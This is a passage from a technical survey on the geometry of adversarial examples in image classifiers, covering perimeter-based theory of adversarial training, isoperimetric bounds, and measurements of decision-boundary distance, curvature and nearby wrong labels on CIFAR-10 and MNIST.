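That minimum size only weakly limits the number of islands in a space with many dimensions. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 spans 16 of the 255 steps in each colour value, so 15 balls fit side by side along each of the 3,072 dimensions. The space of possible images therefore has room for 15^3072, or about 10^3613, non-overlapping balls.

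Bungert and colleagues also proved that, for ℓ2 balls, at least one best classifier has a smooth decision boundary. They construct it by drawing a smooth surface through the space between a solution with its small "cat" parts removed and the same solution with its small "dog" parts removed. Every region between these two is a solution. The resulting boundary is of class C^{1,1/3}, which means that it has a tangent plane at every point, and that the tilt of the plane changes between nearby points by at most a constant times the cube root of the distance between them. Such a boundary has no corners or spikes, but it can still include islands, since a sphere is smooth. The theorem does not establish whether training would find the smooth solution or an irregular one.

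### Very small radii

As ε shrinks, the strips on the two sides of the boundary become thinner, and the penalty depends only on the data at the boundary itself. In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, Bungert and Stinson (2024) proved that Per_ε then approaches an ordinary perimeter weighted by the density of the data. If the densities ρ_cat and ρ_dog vary continuously, the limit is

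$$\mathrm{Per}(A) = \int_{\partial A} \big(\rho_{\text{cat}} + \rho_{\text{dog}}\big)\, dS$$

where ∂A is the decision boundary and dS is an element of its surface. In the first interval example, the boundary is two points where the density is 0.1, so the perimeter is 0.2, and multiplying by ε = 0.5 gives the penalty of 0.1 in the table.

This limit matters most when there are many *Bayes classifiers*, which are classifiers with the lowest possible ordinary risk. Bungert and Stinson proved that, under a regularity condition, solutions of adversarial training converge to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter, at least along some sequence of shrinking radii.

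In one of their examples, the data lie between −2 and 2. Those below −1 are all dogs and those above 1 are all cats. Between −1 and 1, dogs and cats are equally common, each with density 2/16. Any classifier is wrong on half the data in this middle zone, which adds 0.25 to its ordinary risk however often it switches label there. Ordinary training therefore doesn't penalise islands in this zone, but adversarial training does, because each isolated extra island adds between ε/4 and ε/2 to the adversarial risk.

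The same example shows why the theorem needs its regularity condition, which fails here. Under the limit formula for densities with jumps, the perimeter is smallest, at 3/16, when the single boundary is at −1. But for any small positive ε, a boundary at −1 has an adversarial risk of 0.25 + 5ε/16, while one well inside the mixed zone has a lower risk of 0.25 + 4ε/16. The solutions therefore need not approach the classifier with the smallest perimeter.

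Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, excluded such ties by assuming that one label's advantage over the other grows steadily with distance from the Bayes classifier's boundary. Under this and some milder conditions, every point of the best "cat" region under attack lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier's "cat" region. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times ε. Because the bound applies to every point, it rules out "cat" islands of any size further away and, by symmetry, "dog" islands too. This restricts islands much more than the existence of one smooth solution does.

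The new √ε bound is a large improvement on an earlier one by Morris and Murray, but it is still far from applying to image datasets. The earlier bound was proportional to ε^{1/(d+2)}, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, this factor is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for √ε. The constant multiplying √ε, however, typically grows with the dimension, and the version for finite data requires roughly ε^{−3d/2} examples even in its less demanding form. Ignoring constants, that is more than 10^6900 examples for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

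The results of Bungert and Stinson and of Morris and colleagues also assume that every part of the region they cover contains data from at least one class. Photographs are far from filling the space of possible images, and the theorems do not restrict failures in the empty parts.

### Shrinking and splitting

A perimeter penalty should make islands shrink. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, made this precise for a modified form of training. It starts with a Bayes classifier, and each later step finds a new region that has a low Per_ε and is close to the previous one. Changes far from the previous boundary count more heavily. As ε goes to zero, the boundary follows a *mean curvature flow*, in which each point of a surface moves towards the inside of its bend at a speed equal to the curvature there. Another term pushes the boundary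 towards places with less data.

If the data are evenly spread in the plane, a circular island of radius r shrinks at speed 1/r and disappears after a time of r²/2. Small islands therefore disappear first. An island of radius 0.1 lasts 0.005 units of time, and one of radius 1 lasts a hundred times as long.

However, the flow can also split a region in two. A thin neck between two large pieces may shrink until it breaks, which is called pinch-off. The theorem holds only until the first such singularity or until the first island vanishes, so it does not cover changes in the number of pieces. Standard adversarial training also lacks the distance weighting. Without this weighting, the procedure would never move from its starting point if ε is small and the initial boundary is smooth.

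### From ideal classifiers to trained networks

The perimeter formula of Bungert and colleagues holds for finite training sets too, but there the word "perimeter" is misleading. With n training examples, the penalty is the fraction that the classifier gets right but that have a failure in their ball. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a single failure in the ball of a correctly classified one adds 1/50,000 to the penalty, and a thousand islands in the same ball add no more. An island outside all the training balls adds nothing, even if it lies right next to a test image. Any effect of training that discourages such islands must come from how the network generalises from its training images, which the formula does not describe.

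The results on the best classifiers also allow A to be almost any set, so we can delete one island without changing the rest of A. A network's weights affect its answers in many places at once, so removing an island may move the boundary elsewhere. Gradient descent also can't minimise the 0-1 loss, because that loss is flat almost everywhere. Networks are therefore trained on smooth losses such as cross-entropy, which depend on the network's confidence as well as the position of its boundary. If the attack used in training misses an island inside a ball, that island does not contribute to the training loss.

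Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, closed part of this gap. They studied networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, trained on finite data. Their objective adds to the ordinary loss a term for how much the network's output f can change within each ball. They let the number of examples and neurons grow while the radius and the weight penalty shrink at matching rates. With n examples, for instance, the network can have n hidden neurons and the radius can be n^{−1/3}. In the limit, the best networks approach a function that has the lowest possible ordinary risk and, among such functions, minimises

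$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_{*}\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

The first term is the average size of the gradient over the data, measured for ℓ∞ attacks by the sum of the absolute values of its components. The second is a measure of the network's complexity, multiplied by a coefficient α that depends on the strength of the weight penalty. Networks that are not quite optimal have the same limit if their excess loss shrinks faster than the radius. But Lunk and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent makes the excess loss that small, and their theorem does not cover deep networks. Their objective exactly matches standard adversarial training only for the 0-1 loss.

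Their experiments did use networks trained by gradient descent. On a two-dimensional dataset with a strip where many boundaries are equally accurate, ordinary training produced a wiggly boundary and adversarial training produced a much shorter one, as the perimeter formula predicts. The whole boundary is visible in this case. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they measured gradients instead, and found that deep networks trained with larger radii had smaller gradients on average.

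Smaller gradients are weaker evidence about the decision boundary. The average gradient size adds up the perimeters of the regions where f exceeds each threshold, but the decision boundary depends on only one threshold. For example, halving a network's output scores halves its gradients without changing any labels.

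## Why splitting a failure set brings more inputs near it

The penalty in adversarial training counts the correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of a mistake. For a failure set of a given size, that number depends on the set's shape.

Suppose the failures in a plane cover an area of 4. If they form one disc, the region within 0.5 of a failure, including the disc itself, has an area of 8.3. If they form four discs of area 1, far apart, that region has an area of 14.2. No shape of area 4 gives a smaller region than the single disc. This is a version of the isoperimetric inequality, best known for the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area.

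### The smallest possible reach

For a classifier, the share of inputs in a region matters more than its area. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the failure set E has probability p. Let E_ε be the set of all inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of a failure, so that its probability is the reach of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s that Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) restate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, gives the smallest reach possible:

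$$P(E_\varepsilon) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The two sides are equal if E is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary.

If p = 1% and ε = σ, a single half-space of failures begins 2.33σ from the centre of the data, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. Its neighbourhood begins at 1.33σ and contains 9.2% of inputs. If we split the failures into two opposite half-spaces of 0.5% each, they begin at 2.58σ on either side. Their neighbourhoods begin at 1.58σ and together contain 11.5% of inputs. The failure rate is still 1%, but an attacker can cause mistakes on a quarter more inputs.

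Other shapes are much worse. A slab is the region between two parallel flat surfaces, and the slabs in this table are about 0.02σ thick.

| Failure set with a probability of 1% | Components | Reach at ε = σ |
|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 1 | 9.2% |
| Two opposite half-spaces | 2 | 11.5% |
| One thin slab through the centre | 1 | 68.9% |
| Three thin parallel slabs, 2σ apart | 3 | 99.7% |

So at a fixed failure rate, the most robust shape is one piece with a flat boundary, and breaking it into distant fragments lowers robust accuracy. But the reach doesn't determine the number of pieces. The single slab is connected, yet it reaches six times as many inputs as the two half-spaces. A failure set with a reach near the minimum can also have many pieces, since the gaps between them may be much narrower than ε. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds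 a general theory on this distinction, with separate laws for the amount of vulnerable data and the shape of the vulnerable regions.

The inequality is the same for any number of dimensions n, but n affects how large a change is relative to a typical input. If 1% of inputs are failures, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of one. A typical input is about σ√n from the centre, which is 1.7σ in three dimensions and 55σ in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. A change of 2.33σ is therefore larger than that distance in three dimensions, but only about 4% of it in CIFAR-10. Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*, meaning that in many dimensions nearly all the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small.

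### Failures on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on data for which they knew the best shape exactly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network classifies each point by which sphere it is on. Their paper, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, is better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.

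Among failure sets of a given size on a sphere, a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off, has the fewest points near it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner of two concentric spheres in n dimensions wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest failure is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. With μ = 1% and n = 500, this is 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions.

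They then trained 60 networks with three architectures and varying amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its failures were about as far away as the bound allows. This is evidence against failures scattered all over the sphere, which would have been much closer. The evidence depends on the attack having found the nearest failures. If it missed closer ones, the true distances are shorter.

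Another network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere still found failures at an average distance of 0.18. If the error rate was one in 10 million, a cap-shaped failure set would have been an average of 0.23 away, so this one was somewhat less compact than a cap.

One of the three architectures is simple enough for us to count its failure regions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

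$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes mistakes on the inner sphere if any α_i is above 1, and on the outer sphere if any is below 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59. After training on a million examples, most of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than 10⁻¹¹.

The failure set still has at most two pieces on each sphere, even if the network is wrong in hundreds of directions. If exactly one α_i is above 1, the failures on the inner sphere form two opposite pieces. If several are, we can start from any failure and shrink the coordinates whose α_i is not above 1 to zero while staying on the sphere. This only increases the sum, so every point on the way is also a failure. All these paths end on the same lower-dimensional sphere, which is connected and consists entirely of failures, so there is only one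 piece. The same argument works for the outer sphere.

With 50 million training points, all of this network's coefficients ended up in the correct range, and it had no failures. This is consistent with the bound, which restricts only classifiers that make some mistakes. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect network, its average loss fell while its worst loss rose, and an attack could find failures after 1,000 steps.

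### Inputs close to another label

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), has a theorem that covers even classifiers without mistakes. It counts a changed input as adversarial if its label differs from the correct label of the original. Inputs have n values between 0 and 1, so they fill a cube. Take a class c whose decision region covers at most half of the cube. The inputs with other labels then fill at least the other half, and in many dimensions almost every point of the cube is close to a set that large. The probability that the classifier mislabels a random input of class c, or gives another label to some input within an ℓ2 distance ε of it, is at least

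$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U_c is the highest density of the class, and a class that fills the whole cube evenly has U_c = 1. The exponent here follows a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*; the original theorem has −2πε² because of a typo.

If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U_c is 10, and at least 93% of inputs are within a distance of 1 of an input with a different label. By comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically 22.6 apart. If the classifier is perfect, though, the nearby input does belong to the other class, so it is not in the failure set. The theorem therefore bounds the distance from most inputs to a differently labeled input, which need not be a failure.

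It is also nearly useless for the ℓ∞ norm. Consider the half of the cube in which one colour value is below 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change that value by at most 8/255, so the neighbourhood of that half covers only 53.1% of the cube.

The most doubtful assumption is that U_c is small. Photographs are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, which makes U_c enormous and can reduce the guaranteed probability to zero. Shafahi and colleagues showed that adding dimensions alone need not make attacks easier. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that the smallest change that can fool every classifier then grows by a factor of b, as does the ℓ2 length of the image. When they doubled the image width from 28 to 56 pixels and again to 112, the changes needed to fool adversarially trained networks also doubled each time, while ordinarily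 trained networks became easier to fool.

CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as the 56-by-56-pixel digits (3,072 against 3,136), yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that its more varied images are less concentrated, so U_c is smaller. They called the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

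### Trained networks and the half-space prediction

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the Gaussian inequality to real networks by adding Gaussian noise to one image at a time. The noisy copies of an image follow a Gaussian distribution, so the inequality holds for them whatever the distribution of photographs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the copies, the median distance from a copy to the nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the failure set is a half-space. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.23.

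They tested five networks: three for CIFAR-10 (one trained ordinarily, one on noisy images and one adversarially) and two for ImageNet. In all five, the failures were already nearly as far from the noisy copies as the error rate in noise allowed. Failures scattered among the copies, like the thin slabs in the table, would have been much closer. Adversarial training did move the failures further away, but mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, since there was little room to improve the shape of the failure sets. As with the spheres, the distances come from an attack, here PGD with 200 steps, so the true distances may be shorter.

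Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from the original image to its nearest failure. They found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the nearest failure should be 2.33σ away, and for most images it was close to that. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest failures were further away than predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the real deviation may be larger.

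Failures can be further from the image than predicted without violating the inequality, because it limits their distance from the noisy copies, not from the image itself. For example, the failures could be everything outside a large sphere centered on the image. In 3,072 dimensions, such a set can contain 1% of the noisy copies and still be 57σ from the image. We would expect failures to be further away than predicted if the boundary bends around the image.

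Training against small changes also affected accuracy under much larger ones, sometimes lowering it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Lower contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |

On MNIST, adversarial training even reduced accuracy in noise. With noise of 0.3 per pixel, an adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a network can resist small ℓ∞ changes to MNIST images just by rounding each pixel to black or white. The resulting boundary is very different from that of a half-space, so resistance to small changes no longer implies resistance to noise.

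They also drew slices that each passed through an image, a failure found with random noise and one found with an attack. In several slices, both failures lay in the same patch of one wrong label, so at the picture's resolution they belong to one connected component. Other slices were less simple. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, the half-space model predicted a failure labelled "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a failure with a different label at only 0.024.

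### How concentrated are real images?

Noisy copies of one photograph don't represent photographs in general, so the limit for real data depends on how small the reach of a failure set can be among actual images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for failure sets with a small reach. They covered dense clusters of similar images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the failure set. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and found sets with a much smaller reach.

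| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Share of inputs in the failure set | Reach with boxes | Reach with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Gaussian data, 784 dimensions | σ | 5–6% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |

On the Gaussian data, the half-space search came very close to the theoretical minimum of 26.0%, but on the images, the best sets had hardly any inputs within ε of them beyond the failures. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, and a half-space can cut across a direction in which they vary widely. Prescott and colleagues extended the inequality to Gaussians whose spread differs by direction. Under ℓ2, the σ in the formula becomes the standard deviation in the widest direction. If that is ten times ε, and a half-space contains 1% of the inputs, only 1.3% are inside it or within ε of it.

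Trained networks are far from this limit. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of test images without an attack and 52.96% under attack at 8/255, but Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set containing 14.2% of the images with a reach of only 29.2%. For MNIST, their boxes suggested that adversarial training had come close to the limit, with a 10.7% error rate under attack, compared with a best possible 8.3%. Using half-spaces contradicted this by revealing a set with about the same error rate and a reach of only 1.8%.

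These sets are hypothetical. Nobody trained a network that fails on exactly these inputs, and Prescott and colleagues left open whether a network could learn to. But the sets prove that the data's concentration does not force networks to be as vulnerable as they are.

The gap could come from fragmentation, but a single region can also produce it. Gilmer and colleagues compared two half-spaces on MNIST, each a single region with a flat boundary. One cut across the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from an image on average. The other cut across a direction with little variation and contained only 0.01% of the images, but its average distance was 0.084. An ordinary convolutional network fell between them, with an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. A single failure region can therefore be close to nearly every image if its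 boundary is at a bad angle to the data, like the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described.

### Tests since 2025

Recent work treats concentration as something to check. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) describes isoperimetry as an additional assumption about the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the isoperimetric inequality to rotations and to networks with random weights, so its result does not cover the failure sets that training produces.

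Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested Shafahi and colleagues' density assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures, at several resolutions. For each class, they measured the volume of the smallest box that contains the images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary. For the seed photographs at 96 × 96 pixels, the box for an average class has about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the cube's volume. This puts the theorem's lower bound far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The boxes may be too small, because each class of seeds had only 300 original photographs and the rest were altered copies, but the bound would still guarantee nothing if the true volume were thousands of orders of magnitude larger.

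Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, including attacks on adversarially trained networks. One test used the seed photographs and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network. The mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 length of the change rose from 1.7 to 4.6.

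Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The lengths of the changes that fool the networks suggest it is the design. Averaging each large picture down to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it would shorten a change by a factor of about 6.25, so a change to the large picture should need a length of about 10.8 to fool the small network. The network trained on the large pictures was fooled by changes less than half that long.

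## Measured changes in the decision boundary after adversarial training

The perimeter theorem implies that adversarial training favours classifiers with less decision boundary near the data, but the theorem describes ideal classifiers. Nobody can measure the whole boundary of a trained network in 3,072 dimensions, though researchers can measure how far it is from an image in a chosen direction, how strongly it bends there, and which wrong label lies behind it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made these measurements for CIFAR-10 networks with and without adversarial training.

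### Fifty directions around an image

The tests used two designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. Each had one version trained normally and one trained adversarially with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The networks correctly classified all 100 test images, ten from each class.

For each image, a search looks for the shortest change that makes the network wrong. It then looks for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50. Each step minimises

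$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta)} + \kappa\,\|\delta\|$$

over changes δ that cause a mistake, keep every colour value within its range, and are perpendicular to all the earlier changes. The first term falls as the loss L rises, the second keeps the change short, and the coefficient κ sets the balance between them. The search is approximate, so closer failures may exist.

Paiton and colleagues list the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks at several distances. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the percentage of images with a failure within that distance.

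| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training: 1st direction | 2nd | 10th | Adversarial training: 1st direction | 2nd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

Half of the images have a failure within a distance of slightly more than 0.1 for the ordinarily trained network, and this distance rises to between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's figures at a distance of 2 are close to the ordinary network's at 0.25. Adversarial training therefore moved the failures about eight times further away, where they still lie in many perpendicular directions.

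Twenty-eight images still have a failure within the training radius of 0.5, but for 21 of them the search found no second failure perpendicular to the first. We would expect this if a nearly flat boundary cut a single cap off the edge of the ball. But two small patches less than 90 degrees apart could give the same result.

At larger distances the boundary probably bends around the images, because a flat boundary can't explain the results. The search found 50 perpendicular directions leading to failures for every image. A single flat boundary would allow only one, since the first change would point straight at it and every perpendicular direction would run parallel to it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong label, would allow at most nine. An inexact search could also find extra directions that cross a flat boundary, but at growing distances.

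### Between the directions

The 50 changes might still lead to 50 separate regions. To check the space between them, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of the first n changes, for n up to 50. They ran a binary search along the ray from the image in the direction of each mixture to find a point where the label changes.

The distance to the boundary grew smoothly with n but ever more slowly, with most of the growth over the first few dimensions. The adversarially trained network had a lower ratio of the longest ray in each subspace to the longest of the n changes that define it, so the distance to its boundary varied less across the directions the search had found.

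This is good evidence against the pockets hypothesis for both kinds of training, because random mixtures would almost always miss tiny pockets. It is weaker evidence that the failures are connected. If every ray met the boundary, and the distance varied continuously from ray to ray, the failures just behind the boundary would form one connected shell. But two random rays in 50 dimensions are typically within about 8 degrees of perpendicular, so 100 rays leave wide gaps between them.

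The results also exclude every ray that crossed the boundary outside the valid colour range. In some subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the rays for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded crossings are probably further away than the rest, so leaving them out would make the boundary look closer and more even than it is.

Each search along a ray also ends at one crossing, so it doesn't show whether the failures behind that crossing stop after a short distance or continue across the input space, and it misses any island further out. A binary search can even skip a thin island in front of the crossing it finds, because if the midpoint of the ray has the correct label, the search continues only in the outer half.

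The measurements were harder to make on MNIST. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the 500 test images. For the ordinarily trained network, 90% of the rays in a six-dimensional subspace reached the boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values. Many MNIST pixels are already fully black or white, so the images lie at the edge of that range.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and WideResNet had similar distances to the decision boundary. After adversarial training, the distance was larger for the WideResNet than for the ResNet-50, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training.

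### Flatter boundaries

The curvature of a boundary describes how quickly it departs from its tangent plane. Near any point, we can describe the boundary by its height g above the tangent plane at that point. The *principal curvatures* there are, up to sign, the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of g. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them at each point. They all equal 1/r on a sphere of radius r and zero on a flat boundary. By convention, a curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away.

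*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) used positive curvature to explain why one small change can fool an ordinarily trained network on most images. It found that the boundaries near different images bend around those images in the same directions, so a step in such a direction crosses the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat.

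The first measurements of how adversarial training affects curvature looked at the curvature of the loss instead of the decision boundary. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and trained them for 10 or 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. They computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input at 100 test images. The extra training made the eigenvalues much smaller.

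They also derived a link between loss curvature and robustness. Suppose the loss is quadratic near an image, with gradient g and a largest eigenvalue ν, and must rise by c before the network makes a mistake. The shortest change r that causes a mistake then satisfies

$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^{2}}}-1\right)$$

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, this guaranteed distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, so the bound was fairly tight for the more robust network.

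Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on loss curvature and no adversarial examples, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it. The network classified 36.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. Reducing loss curvature was therefore enough to produce most of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

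The loss can be strongly curved where the decision boundary is flat. For example, if a network's output depends only on one weighted sum of the pixels, the boundary is flat however sharply the loss bends as that sum changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured only the curvature of the loss, though the slices they drew through the boundary looked flatter after adversarial training.

Paiton and colleagues computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary itself, for 50 images and ten directions per image. They used networks with a smooth activation function because the usual ReLU has a kink where its second derivative is undefined. They also checked several curvature formulas on spheres, where the right answer is known. On a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where every principal curvature is 0.1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis (2019) was off by about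 150,000 on average, while their new formula was off by less than 10⁻¹⁶. They say the older formula may have been correct in the cases its author used it for.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary near adversarial examples and at points between two test images, with a larger effect close to the images. Every boundary point had some positive and some negative curvatures, but the ordinarily trained network's average curvature near images tended to be negative. This is compatible with the 2017 finding, since a boundary can bend around an image in a few shared directions and away from it in most others.

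The boundary bent much more in the directions the search had found than in random ones, and the two kinds of training also differed less in random directions. A smaller test on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions, gave largely the same results.

Curvature is relevant to islands because a small closed surface must bend sharply. If an island fits inside a ball of radius r, its surface has at least one point where every principal curvature is at least 1/r in magnitude. An upper limit on curvature everywhere would therefore rule out islands below a certain size. But Paiton and colleagues measured curvature only at the crossings their searches found. A flatter boundary there doesn't exclude a small, sharply curved island elsewhere, even in the same perturbation ball.

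### More wrong labels nearby

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong label the network gave in each of the 50 directions. For each class they computed the entropy of these labels,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where p_j is the share of the failures with wrong label j. It is zero if all of them have the same label and highest if all nine wrong labels are equally common.

| Correct label | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarial |
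|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Adversarial training raised the entropy for all classes except bird and ship in the ResNet-50, but for only six of the ten classes in the WideResNet, where the entropy for cats fell. The average across classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70 in the ResNet-50 and from 1.59 to 1.66 in the WideResNet. Paiton and colleagues used only ten images per class and tested only one trained copy of each CIFAR-10 network, so the figures for single classes may partly reflect chance.

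They interpret the greater variety as a sign that the nearby labels depend less on which classes resemble each other. Distance may also contribute, because the 50 changes are longer for an adversarially trained network, and a wider search around an image can reach more decision regions.

A greater variety of labels does not mean that the failure set has more pieces, since one connected component can span several wrong labels.

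### Many loss maxima in one ball

The rays all start from the image, so they could miss failures elsewhere in its perturbation ball. Mądry and colleagues had explored the ball by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, running each search until the loss stopped rising.

The searches ended at many different local maxima. These were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, or about 1.4 in ℓ2 distance for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The changes that led to them were nearly perpendicular to each other. Yet for any one image and network, the maxima all had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

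Two separate maxima of the loss can lie in the same failure region, depending on how far the loss falls between them. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With ten labels, as Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, a loss above −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 guarantees a mistake, because some other label must have a higher probability. A loss below −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.7 guarantees a correct answer. Between these values, whether the network is correct depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels.

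Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between maxima. The loss was highest at the ends and fell by a constant factor in the middle, but stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the ball. If the loss falls from 8 to 4, the network misclassifies every point on the line, but if it falls from 3 to 1.5, the network may classify points in the middle correctly. The second case is more likely after adversarial training because the maxima are lower, though a curved path might still join the two failures.

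Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, looked for such curved paths. They ran PGD twice on the same image from different random starts, giving two changes δ₁ and δ₂ that both fool the network, and joined them by the curve

$$B(t) = (1-t)^2\,\delta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\delta_c + t^2\,\delta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

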